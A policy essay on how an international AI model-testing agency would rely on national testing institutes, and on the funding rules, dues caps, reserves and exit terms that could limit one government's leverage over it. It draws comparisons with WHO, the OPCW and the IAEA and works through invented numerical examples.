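Having several suppliers helped most, but only when more than one of them could do the step that failed. The measles network had hundreds of laboratories and could have divided most of the CDC's technical work among them, but one government paid for the coordination that connected them. An agency needs to count its suppliers for each step, including routine ones such as shipping samples and buying reagents.

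The IAEA and the OPCW also control how samples reach the laboratories. This does little to stop a government from withdrawing its laboratory, but makes it harder for the government to use the laboratory to change a result. An AI agency might do something similar by planting a weakness in a model and checking whether national testing institutes find it.

Laboratories that governments need for their own purposes can survive when an agency runs short of money. During the OPCW's budget crisis in 2026, the specialists in its members' defence laboratories did not depend on the organization for their salaries. The OPCW was therefore not at risk of losing its ability to analyse samples, though it might have been unable to send inspectors to collect them.

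A government may withdraw what it lends an agency even when it benefits too. Measles no longer circulated naturally in the United States, so American outbreaks began with infections from abroad. The United States gave the measles network $8 million a year, which helped detect those infections at their source, but it cut the money during a large outbreak in Texas. Self-interest seems to protect borrowed work best when the benefit is immediate and officials can't easily get it elsewhere, as with the choice of next winter's vaccine at the February 2025 influenza meeting.

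All four systems can draw on more laboratories than an AI agency that relied on two or three national institutes. If such an agency copied the OPCW's rule that two laboratories must analyse each sample, it would need at least three institutes that could each run every important test. With only two, either government could stop the testing by withdrawing its institute.

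## Who would test models for an AI agency, and what they could withhold

Few governments had model testers to lend in December 2026. Britain's institute appears to be the largest. The United States spends much less on testing but is home to most of the leading developers. Of the three, only the European Union has a legal right to test models. Seven other governments work with them in a network of testing bodies.

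### The institutes and their access to models

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can redirect its work. Its American counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million a year. The British institute gets almost six times as much according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and about eight times as much according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), or roughly $60 million to $80 million a year. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff. AI Directory lists more than 100 technical staff at the British institute, which suggests that CAISI has a few dozen people.

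The funding gap may widen. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement did not specify a period, but if spread over three years, the money would add £40 million a year.

No British law requires developers to let the institute test their models, so the institute depends on their agreement. For example, it has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

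CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. By late October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously backed a bill to authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say how much CAISI needed. If the bill passes, Congress will still have to approve the money separately.

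CAISI would have little capacity to spare for an AI agency. IFP, an American think tank, found that a lack of experts already made briefings to American policymakers infrequent and left many of their critical questions unanswered. An international agency would probably have to wait behind those policymakers.

In the United States, too, developers give the government access to their models voluntarily. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The developers may supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*).

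A month later President Trump ordered several agencies to design a broader voluntary framework. His order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. It rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An AI agency negotiating with Washington would therefore not know what the developers had promised, or whether the terms let CAISI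 share anything with foreigners.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a firmer legal basis. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses. But this power exists to enforce the act, for instance when a developer's documents do not show whether it has complied. The act also limits which foreign authorities can receive confidential information, so the Office could compel a test for its own purposes and still be unable to give the results to an AI agency. The Office has many tasks besides testing, so its total staff and budget would overstate the testing capacity it could lend the agency.

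The smaller institutes have mostly published work on methods, at least through the network. Canada launched its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, not far below what the United States spends on CAISI, so the American centre's importance doesn't come from its budget.

### A network with no money of its own

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The United Kingdom became its coordinator at the same time.

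The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) cites a draft document that also called the change a "re-focus". Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The network may have followed these two, its most prominent members, but the other members may also have preferred a narrower and more technical job.

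The network seems to have no budget. Its announcements describe meetings, papers and a coordinator, but no dues, shared fund or secretariat. It has held its meetings alongside events that many of the same people attend anyway, including machine-learning conferences in San Diego and Seoul. If it has no budget, members have no contributions to earmark, but the network would still lose a departing member's staff time and knowledge.

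So far the members have agreed on how to test models. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the points that emerged from San Diego, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and state how uncertain the results are. In Seoul in 2026 the network completed its first guide to good practice, which covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities. The guide is for outside evaluators generally and doesn't commit any member to test a particular model or to share what it finds.

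### What a government could withhold

In 2026 the United States interrupted CAISI's work several times, although none of the disputes involved a foreign partner. Transformer reported that in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

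In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of leading models, according to a report cited in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) and based on several people familiar with the decision. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing, in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Congress started asking questions in August, but ABC News was still describing CAISI as silent in November. By then, two former officials said, the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

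If CAISI had been testing models for an AI agency, the agency could have lost its main contact in April and the test results in June, while the United States was still a member and had not given notice of withdrawal.

NIST does, however, list a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the reports of the order. One listing can't establish a pattern, but a government that published its findings on a rival's models and not on its own country's would be a poor source of test results for an international body. Even if each report were accurate, together they could mislead members.

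A supplying government could withhold at least five things. The speeds below are estimates based on what governments have done at CAISI, WHO and elsewhere.

| What the institute supplies | How its government could withhold it | How fast | What the agency would still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Recall them or give them other work | Days | Any methods they had written down |
| Test suites | Refuse copies or stop updating them | At once | Old copies, which become less useful |
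| Computing | Close the agency's accounts | The same day | Whatever it rents for itself |
| Access to unreleased models | Stop passing it on | By the next release | Models already available to the public |
| Results | Classify, delay or edit them | At once | Results it already holds |

Results are probably the easiest thing to withhold, because the government doesn't have to move anyone or switch anything off. It might only need to delay them. If the institute gets a model 30 days before the developer's other partners do, but reports to the agency six weeks after it starts testing, the agency will learn of a danger after those partners already have the model.

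American secrecy rules may also prevent CAISI from sharing results even if it wants to. The June order sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and puts the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, in charge of deciding which models count as "covered". Senator Budd reads the order as also letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is less clear, but either way the order doesn't provide for sharing them with an international body.

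Some withholding is reasonable. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a paper in which the Canadian institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive data on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tests. Such data could help an attacker. Developers might also train a model on published test questions, deliberately or not, and the model would then score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

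An assessor therefore can't treat every refusal as pressure, but can check whether the institute withholds the same material from everyone. If the institute had shared a biological test suite with the agency for two years and stopped a week after losing a vote, security would be an unconvincing explanation.

### Whether a specialist institute would set the agenda

An institute that offers to test models only for hacking ability is making something like an earmarked gift. The agency's members might rank biological weapons first, but the agency can test only for what its suppliers know how to test. In one respect, this limits an agency more than earmarked money does. WHO could at least move its small core funding to neglected subjects, but an agency with no testers of its own could not reassign borrowed hacking experts to test for biological weapons risks.

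This is an inference from what happened at WHO, FAO and other agencies, since no AI agency exists to check it against. There is direct evidence, though, that governments steer their own institutes towards particular risks. The classified tests in the American order cover only hacking. When the House Science Committee took up the CAISI bill in June, it added a duty to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own. An institute with such instructions would naturally offer an agency the work it was already doing.

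The French institute's contribution to the network gives a defensible reason for this. It recommends that evaluators with limited time and computing power first ask what decision a test will inform, and for whom. A national institute that follows this sensible advice will start with its own government's decisions.

The network's record provides some evidence that a member can shape shared work without paying for it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes CAISI's participation as a way to promote practices that "reflect American values" and reports that many of CAISI's efforts made it into the consensus. The guide completed in Seoul builds most notably on a NIST document, and a government that brings a finished draft has an advantage over nine others that would have to write one.

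But NIST was writing for an American audience and had a reason to claim credit. The other members may have used its draft because it was good. They also agreed that evaluators should test models in different languages and cultures, which the United States is unlikely to have demanded. Even if the United States did set the agenda, the others had plenty of room to contribute. Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper on a question that the network had left open.

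None of this settles whether the inference about specialist institutes is right, because the network has agreed on methods but has not published a ranking of the risks its members should test for. If it publishes one, an assessor could compare the ranking with the tests that members then carry out together. If those tests followed the institutes' existing specialties more closely than the ranking, that would support the inference.

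The network's record shows that agreement on methods doesn't bind a member. In February 2026 the members, including the United States, endorsed reporting that would let others repeat an evaluation. Four months later the US government stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

### An invented example: losing the largest of three institutes

Suppose an AI agency needs 24 evaluations a year. Institute A supplies 12, B supplies 8 and C supplies 4, so their shares are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The concentration index is 0.25 + 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.39, which gives about 2.6 effective suppliers.

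A's government then withdraws its institute. The agency builds a replacement at a steady pace over two years. The replacement can do 6 evaluations a year after the first year and all 12 after the second.

If A stops at once, the agency is short by 12 evaluations a year at first and by none after two years. The shortfall shrinks steadily, so it averages 6 a year, and the agency loses 12 evaluations over the two years.

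If A instead gives one year's notice and keeps working, the replacement is half built when A leaves. The shortfall starts at 6 evaluations a year and closes within another year, so the loss is only 3. If B and C can also immediately take on 3 more evaluations a year between them, the shortfall starts smaller and closes six months sooner.

| What happens | Shortfall at the start | Time to close it | Evaluations lost |
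|---|---|---|---|
| A stops at once | 12 a year | 2 years | ½ × 12 × 2 = 12 |
| A stops at once; B and C add 3 a year | 9 a year | 1.5 years | ½ × 9 × 1.5 = 6.75 |
| A works through a year's notice | 6 a year | 1 year | ½ × 6 × 1 = 3 |
| A works through a year's notice; B and C add 3 a year | 3 a year | 0.5 years | ½ × 3 × 0.5 = 0.75 |

With these numbers, a year's notice prevents more of the loss than the spare capacity does. But that holds only if A keeps working at full speed throughout the year, which the American staff lent to WHO did not do. The loss doubles from 3 to 6 if A works at half speed during its notice year, and returns to 12 if A does no work.

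The assumption of steady replacement is also optimistic. A new institute might produce nothing usable for two years while it hires and trains staff, gets access to models and proves that its results are reliable. In that case, the agency would lose 24 evaluations after a sudden stop, or 12 if it had a full year's notice.

Neither the totals nor the figure of 2.6 effective suppliers shows which kind of testing would be lost. Suppose that 4 of A's 12 yearly evaluations concern biological weapons and that only A can do them. Suppose also that the agency replaces each kind of work at the same steady pace over two years, while B and C use their spare capacity for other risks. If A stops suddenly, the agency loses about 7 of the 48 evaluations it needs over those two years, or 15 per cent, but it loses 4 of its 8 biological evaluations, including 3 of the 4 due in the first year. If it cannot do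 any biological evaluations until the new team is complete, it loses all 8.

### Where the comparison with laboratories breaks down

An evaluation of an AI model is most useful around the time the model is released. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had about the same hacking ability as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was 6 to 10 months. If an agency misses a dangerous ability in a closed model, a freely available model may have it within a year. In the invented example, the agency can't make up for the lost evaluations by testing more during A's notice year, because the models it will need to test later don't exist yet.

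The rapid ageing of tests also helps the agency, because a replacement institute could catch up faster than a new measles laboratory could, if it found the staff. The laboratory has to match methods that older ones have refined for decades, but much of an AI institute's library of tests will soon be too easy for new models. Test software also costs almost nothing to copy, so the agency could keep a working version of a borrowed suite after its owner left.

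Besides borrowing from governments, an agency could hire private firms, which can supply some of the same help. Scale AI, for example, built DualChem, a benchmark for judging the chemical risks of AI models, through a partnership with CAISI and published it in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Hiring such firms would be more like buying inspection equipment than replacing the influenza centre in Atlanta. It would not help with classified tests, and the firms would still need access to the models.

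Access to closed models depends first on the developers. Outside the EU, a national institute can usually test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, whereas the OPCW does not need a company's permission to analyse a soil sample. A government might therefore keep its commitments to the agency and still have nothing to offer because a company had withdrawn access.

Developers can also become large suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, compared with £100 million from the government. The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats. It is separate from the AI Security Institute, and its announced job is not to test models. But a testing body that took similar help would depend on the companies it was judging.

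A government that hosts leading developers has leverage regardless of what it pays, like the leverage the United States had over postal rates. The June order invites developers to work with Washington in choosing the trusted partners that get early access to their most capable models. The United States could therefore help to keep an AI agency from becoming a trusted partner, even without being a member of the agency or owing it any money. It might want to do so, because CAISI's stated tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and some American officials would probably see the agency's tests as a step towards such regulation.

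Measures of dependence based on money or borrowed staff would therefore understate American influence over an AI agency, possibly by a lot. Even an agency that took nothing from CAISI would still need models that American companies control.

This influence has limits, because the EU can demand access to models on its market and anyone can test an open-weight model without permission. An agency that lost early access to closed American models could still examine open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 in full. But these trail the best closed models by several months, at least in hacking, so the agency would know least about the models its members most wanted tested.

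## Funding rules and exit terms that weaken both levers

Funding and exit rules that members agree on before an AI agency opens can limit how far one donor steers its work and how much of that work stops when a government leaves. No funding rule, however, can make an American company give the agency an unreleased model. Other agencies have tried most of these rules, with mixed results, and each has drawbacks. The examples below assume an annual budget of $100 million.

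### Existing funding proposals for AI

The cost of an AI body depends mostly on its job. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) compares the budgets of 20 existing organizations and estimates a cost of $5 million to $50 million a year for a body that reports on the state of the science, $50 million to $500 million for one that enforces standards, and $1 billion to $10 billion for one that runs joint research. An agency that tests models would probably fall in the middle range.

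Curl's most demanding principle is that the body should be able to carry out its core functions even if every voluntary contribution stopped. The body will probably have to make decisions that upset the United States or China, so Curl would use voluntary money only for extras such as one-off reports. Borrowed testers are also a voluntary contribution, so a body that paid all its bills from dues but borrowed all its testers would not meet this principle.

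In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the Secretary-General proposes a Global Fund for AI, which would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help the countries with the least AI capacity obtain computing power, data and skills. Governments and foundations would give the money voluntarily, and none of it would pay for testing advanced models. Donors would have some control because they would sit on the steering committee alongside UN bodies and representatives of the recipients. But a fund that makes grants for a few years can survive the loss of a donor by making fewer grants, while a testing agency would find it harder to cut back because it needs its specialists every year.

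The UN plan has a price but leaves out testing, while Curl's primer allows for audits of AI companies but does not work out what each country would owe. Anyone judging the British and UN proposals of November 2026 for international oversight of AI should ask whether they include testing and who would pay for it.

### A larger share from dues

The most direct protection against earmarking is to pay for more of the budget from dues. In 2022, WHO's members agreed to raise dues in steps from 16 per cent of the budget in 2020–21 to 50 per cent by 2028–29 if possible, and by 2030–31 at the latest. PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO* put the eventual gain at roughly $600 million a year.

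Members have approved two of the five steps so far, each a rise of 20 per cent. The first, in May 2023, raised members' total dues for two years from about $957 million to $1,148 million. The United States then failed to pay, and WHO cut the dues it expected for 2024–25 to $887 million, less than it had billed before the rise. The second, in May 2025, was nominally worth $229.6 million over two years, according to Devex's *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back*. Without the American share, it comes to about $90 million a year.

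The Director-General said in a May 2026 speech that the other three rises are due in 2027, 2029 and 2031 (WHO 2026). Devex gives the goal as $2,182 million, which must be a two-year figure. WHO's members, including the United States, now owe $1,378 million for two years, so three equal rises of about 17 per cent would reach the goal. If the United States never pays, the other members' dues will have to rise by about 27 per cent each time. The timetable also seems to have slipped. Both rises so far took effect in the January after members approved them, so a rise approved in May 2031 would first apply to the 2032–33 budget, after the original deadline.

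Dues can cover a larger percentage of a budget just because the budget has shrunk, so an assessor should also track dues in dollars. Dues from members other than the United States cover about 26 per cent of WHO's $4.2 billion base budget for 2026–27, but they would have covered only 20 per cent of the $5.3 billion that the secretariat first proposed. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* reports that the share had fallen to 17 per cent. It doesn't make clear what this is a percentage of, but the figure seems to describe 2025, before the second rise in dues took effect.

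Raising dues is slow because nearly every member gets a larger bill. Health Policy Watch reported that when WHO's board debated the second rise, China's delegate complained that China did not know how much more it would owe or how WHO would calculate it. An agency can answer that complaint by publishing each member's bill with the proposal. Indonesia's health minister Budi Gunadi Sadikin, a candidate to lead WHO from 2027, says that countries must pay more, but also that WHO should rethink its spending priorities instead of chasing replacement funds (CNA's *Countries must pay more towards WHO* (2026)).

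Dues seem to hold up better than voluntary contributions when governments cut spending. Germany's draft budget for 2027 cuts global health funding but slightly raises its payment of WHO dues, according to *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* (Sassmannshausen, 2026).

An AI agency would probably find it easier to start with high dues than to raise them later. Its members would also have to choose a scale for dividing the cost. Curl favours charging members in line with what they gain, as the International Maritime Organization does by basing dues on the size of each member's merchant fleet. A scale based on AI revenue or computing power would follow the same logic, but the United States and China would pay the most, which would make the agency more dependent on them. The UN scale spreads the cost more widely.

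Higher dues weaken earmarking, but they can strengthen a threat to leave or withhold payment because more of the agency's income depends on members paying them. WHO's members owed nearly $360 million in dues at the end of 2025, according to UN Geneva (2026). An agency that relies on dues therefore needs a reserve and a limit on how much each member contributes.

### A limit on what one government pays

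The table shows how limits below the UN's 22 per cent would affect FAO's scale, under which the United States pays 22 per cent and China 20 per cent. The last column assumes that the remaining members share the loss in proportion to their dues.

| Highest share allowed | Rise in other members' dues when the limit starts | Further rise if the United States leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | None | 28% |
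| 15% | 21% | 18% |
| 10% | 38% | 11% |

A lower cap makes a member's departure less disruptive, but the other members pay more every year, whether or not anyone leaves. A cap of 15 per cent might be a reasonable compromise for a new agency, provided the poorest members keep their very low minimum rates.

A limit on dues does not apply to gifts. Curl recommends three rules that the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas proposed for gifts: a minimum number of donors for each project, a limit on any one donor's share of a programme, and an advance list of acceptable restrictions. For example, a donor might be allowed to reserve its money for vaccines, but not for vaccines made in its own country.

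Under these rules, WHO could not have let one government pay the whole central budget of its measles laboratory network. But the rules can shrink useful programmes. The Gates Foundation supplied 56.5 per cent of WHO's polio funding in 2022 and 2023. If WHO had limited each donor to half of the total, and nobody else had given more, the foundation could only have matched the other donors' 43.5 per cent, and the programme would have lost 13 per cent of its money. A limit of a quarter would have cut its funding by at least 42 per cent. A gentler rule would let a donor exceed the limit if the excess went into core funding or the reserve.

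### Pooled gifts and longer pledges

Governments that refuse to pay higher dues may agree to attach fewer conditions to their voluntary contributions. In 2016 humanitarian donors and agencies launched the Grand Bargain, which asked donors to give at least 30 per cent of their funding with no earmark or only a soft one, such as a broad theme. By 2025 it had more than 70 signatories, which controlled 95 per cent of global humanitarian spending. But it produced no lasting move away from earmarking, according to a 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The target did not change governments' desire to show taxpayers that they controlled how their aid was spent.

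The commentary argues that the deeper problem is reliance on a few donors, since four governments supply almost half the funding of more than 200 multilateral organizations. I agree when a donor leaves, because it can withdraw flexible funding as easily as earmarked funding. But earmarks on the remaining money make the loss harder to absorb. In 2025 WHO forecast a shortfall of $210 million against its approved budget, but $317 million against the cost of its existing staff. It attributed the difference mainly to the large amount of earmarked money.

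An AI agency could put its funding requirements in its financial regulations, which would bind the secretariat, instead of relying on donors' promises. It might require donors to give $1 of core funding for every $2 they earmark, which would leave a third of gifts flexible. It could also charge donors the full overhead cost of their projects, a policy the European Union supports at WHO, according to EEAS's *WHA79*. Some donors would respond by giving less or by paying a national institute directly, but the agency may be able to accept that loss if dues already cover its core work.

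WHO has also tried raising money in a pledging round, in which donors promise several years' gifts at once. The working group behind its financing reform wanted flexible money to cover the whole base budget, and suggested exploring a fund that donors would refill periodically (WHO). The draft text that members negotiated for the round still allowed earmarked or single-year gifts. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Budget Replenishment Text Keeps Door Open to 'Earmarked' Donations* reports that many people believed the United States had insisted on allowing earmarks. A round on those terms may raise more money but does little to weaken either lever.

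Legally binding pledges offer more protection. Governments that support the vaccine alliance Gavi through its bond scheme commit to making payments for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by those pledges, Gavi gets the proceeds at once, and the governments' later payments go to the bondholders. A government that came to dislike Gavi's decisions would still owe its payments, and Gavi would already have spent the proceeds. The United Nations report says the scheme nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years, and suggests similar bonds for AI capacity-building.

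Bonds give the agency money now that it would otherwise receive later, but investors charge interest, so bonds suit a one-off cost, such as setting up a testing team, better than salaries. To cover running costs, the agency could stagger ordinary pledges so that a quarter of them expire each year. One bad pledging round would then put only a quarter of the pledged money at risk.

### Fees on users and AI developers

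Governments have less financial leverage over an agency that charges for its services. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets nearly all its revenue this way, so a government that left would take little money with it unless its companies also stopped applying for patents. Other organizations rely less on such income. Curl reports that the International Organization for Standardization earned nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of its standards, and that the International Telecommunication Union recovered 20.9 per cent of its 2024 budget through publication sales and filing charges.

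Curl suggests that an AI body charge about 45 companies roughly $200,000 each for a yearly audit. That would raise $9 million, which Curl rounds up to $10 million. The fees would cover less than a tenth of a $100 million budget, and only if member states passed laws requiring the audits. The United States could cut this income sharply by not passing such a law, or by repealing one.

A levy large enough to fund the whole agency would make it dependent on the companies that paid the levy. If companies paid in proportion to their AI revenue, a few of them would probably supply most of the money, and many of those would be based in the countries whose influence the levy was supposed to reduce. The agency would also be judging the models of the companies that paid its staff. Members could lower this risk by fixing the levy in law, collecting it through national tax authorities and charging it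 regardless of test results, but the companies could still lobby their governments to cut the rate.

The United Nations report suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. On $1 trillion of transactions, this would bring in $100 million to $500 million, but the companies could stop giving at any time. The report compares the idea to the charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. That charge has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. The comparison leaves out an important advantage of the ticket charge. It falls on so many passengers that none of them has leverage over Unitaid.

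An AI agency should probably keep fees to a modest share of its income and pay its testers from dues.

### Reserves and an endowment

A reserve gives members time to respond when a government stops paying. Its minimum size is the largest payer's yearly dues multiplied by the number of years the others would need to replace them. If the largest payer owes 22 per cent of $100 million in yearly dues and replacing it takes a year, the agency needs $22 million. If the second-largest payer, which owes 20 per cent, might stop at the same time, the agency needs $42 million. Members could build a $25 million reserve by paying an extra 5 per cent on their dues for five years.

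A reserve is hard to maintain because finance ministries dislike seeing cash sit idle, and an agency with a permanent shortfall will be tempted to spend it on ordinary costs. WHO spent $3.4 billion in 2025 against revenue of $3.1 billion, and the Center for Global Development says it was still drawing on its reserves. The rules should therefore let the agency draw on the reserve only when a member fails to pay, and should require the other members to refill it within a fixed time. The IAEA's cash crisis shows that a reserve may be empty when the agency needs it if late payers are expected to refill it.

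An endowment goes further, because the agency spends only the investment income and keeps the principal. In 2012, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, proposed a €2 billion endowment for the IAEA, funded entirely by private donors (*Alternate Funding Sources for the International Atomic Energy Agency*). At a yearly return of 4 per cent after inflation, it would provide €80 million a year. The United States owes the IAEA about €110 million in dues for 2026, so the endowment could have replaced nearly three-quarters of the American share indefinitely.

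The researchers proposed the endowment because the agency's budget had hardly grown in real terms for most of two decades. They wanted the money for purposes other than protecting the agency, including new equipment and technical help for developing countries. The endowment would have given the agency little extra protection if members had used it as a reason to keep dues flat.

On the same assumptions, an AI agency would need an endowment of $550 million, or five and a half years of its whole budget, to replace a payer of $22 million a year. The private donors best able to provide that much would include AI companies and their owners. A reserve is much cheaper and deals with the most likely problem, so it should come first.

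### Terms for leaving

Exit clauses vary more than their reputation as standard legal wording suggests. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) found treaties that let a member leave at any time, only after a fixed number of years, only at set intervals, or only on a single occasion. The most common kind requires advance notice and sometimes bars withdrawal for an initial period, as FAO does for four years.

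The United States gave WHO a year's notice of leaving but withdrew its gifts and staff long before the year ended, so notice of leaving is not enough. Each important contribution needs its own notice period, at least as long as the agency would take to replace it. If other members can replace lost dues in one year but a new testing team takes two years to build, the notice should be one year for dues and two for testers. The agreement should also specify how much work a departing institute will do during its notice period, because in the invented example of three institutes, a year's notice saved no evaluations if the departing institute did no work.

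A departing member should owe dues until the day its membership ends. Helfer notes that under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends a state's future obligations but not those it has already incurred. Collecting the money is harder, since few treaties outside trade can credibly impose financial penalties. An agency could ask each member to deposit one year's dues on joining, and keep the deposit if the member left with unpaid bills. The deposits could form part of the reserve, but they would make joining more expensive.

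The text should also say that membership ends on the stated date even if the debt remains, to avoid a dispute like the one between WHO and the United States.

The last exit term should give the agency a permanent right to keep using its copy of any test suite it has borrowed, along with the results and written methods it has received. This right has to be explicit, since a government might otherwise argue that permission to use the suite ended with its membership. The agency can't expect updates after the institute that supplied the suite leaves, because withdrawal ends future obligations. Institutes will probably share less on these terms, especially for biological and cyber tests. An independent custodian could hold the most sensitive material and release it to approved staff if the supplier left.

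### Testing capacity the agency controls

Good exit terms are of little use if nobody at the agency can run the tests. A core team about the size of CAISI might take a tenth of the agency's budget. It could run a minimum set of tests on the most important models, check the national institutes' results and train new suppliers, although it could not replace two or three of those institutes.

This team weakens both levers because it can work on the risks that members rank highest, even if no government offers to test for them, and can continue when an institute leaves. Apart from salaries, the main drawback is competition for staff. Hiring from the national institutes would weaken the bodies the agency borrows from, and paying much less than AI companies would make it hard to hire anyone.

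For each important kind of test, the agency also needs two suppliers, one of which can be the core team. If it needs four biological evaluations a year, it could ask institute A to do three and institute B to do one, so that B's staff stay in practice. Occasionally both should test the same model to check whether their results agree. This duplicates some work, and governments may refuse to let each other see their biological tests, in which case the core team has to be the second supplier.

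Copies of test suites lose value as models improve, and software often fails when its authors are not there to help. Once a year, the core team should run each borrowed suite without its owner's help, to find out which copies are out of date while the agency can still ask for new ones. The agency should also make its own access agreements with developers, so that it does not automatically lose access to the models when an institute leaves.

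| Rule | Lever it mainly weakens | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Larger share from dues | Earmarking | The share rises only because the budget shrinks |
| Limit on each payer | Threats to leave | One government's gifts take it far above the limit |
| Pooled or lightly earmarked gifts | Earmarking | The agency is fully funded on paper but cannot pay some of its staff |
| Multi-year pledges | Threats to leave | Payments fall behind pledges, or most pledges expire together |
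| Fees | Both | A handful of companies pay most of them |
| Reserve | Threats to leave | The agency uses it in years when every member pays |
| Endowment | Both | Members cut dues as its income grows |
| Notice for each contribution | Threats to leave | Work slows soon after a government gives notice |
| Dues payable to the end | Threats to leave | Members stop paying when they announce their exit |
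| Right to keep tools and data | Threats to leave | Suppliers stop sending new versions |
| Core testing team | Both | Its staff mostly manage outside institutes and no longer test |
| Two suppliers for each test | Both | The second has not run the test in the past year |

### Whether powerful states would still join

A government with leading AI developers may refuse to join an agency that it cannot easily influence or leave. Research on exit clauses supports this objection. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that states want a right to leave as insurance against being outvoted later. Rich states can need this insurance too, because wealth doesn't help a government whose views differ from the majority's when every member has one vote. The United States could easily be in that position at an AI agency.

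In their model, the members of an organization form a majority and a minority, and both gain from the initial agreement. The majority can later adopt policies that benefit it at the minority's expense. Suppose membership is worth 30 to the minority, and a new policy would reduce that value by x. If leaving is free, the minority will leave once x exceeds 30, so the majority has a reason to keep x at or below 30.

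By the same reasoning, with an exit penalty of 20, the minority will accept any x up to 50, because staying at x = 50 leaves it at −20 (30 − 50), which is no worse than leaving. The majority can therefore take 20 more than it could without the penalty. A government that foresees this will not join unless something else limits x, such as a veto over the policies it fears most.

The pattern of exit clauses in treaties fits this theory. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, report exit clauses in 41 per cent of organizations that decide unanimously, 57 per cent of those that decide by majority with one vote per state, and 77 per cent of those with weighted votes. States that already have a veto seem to have less need for an exit clause. This is a correlation, and organizations with different voting rules differ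 in other ways, but the researchers' statistical analysis of organizations created between 1945 and 2014 supports the same conclusion.

Helfer sees a similar trade-off. Easy exit encourages more states to join and accept deeper commitments, since they can leave if the agreement turns out badly. But it also makes them more likely to leave, or threaten to, whenever the rules become inconvenient. Members who expect others to leave have less reason to invest in the agreement. A strict exit clause discourages governments from joining if they are not serious about staying, but at an AI agency it might also keep out the government whose companies matter most.

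Banning withdrawal would do little for the agency, because states have left WHO, UNESCO and other organizations whose treaties had no exit clause. Allowing it may do little harm. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications. Daßler and colleagues say that exit clauses do not make withdrawal more likely, although they warned in an earlier paper that the clauses might do so in the long run if the nature of cooperation changes.

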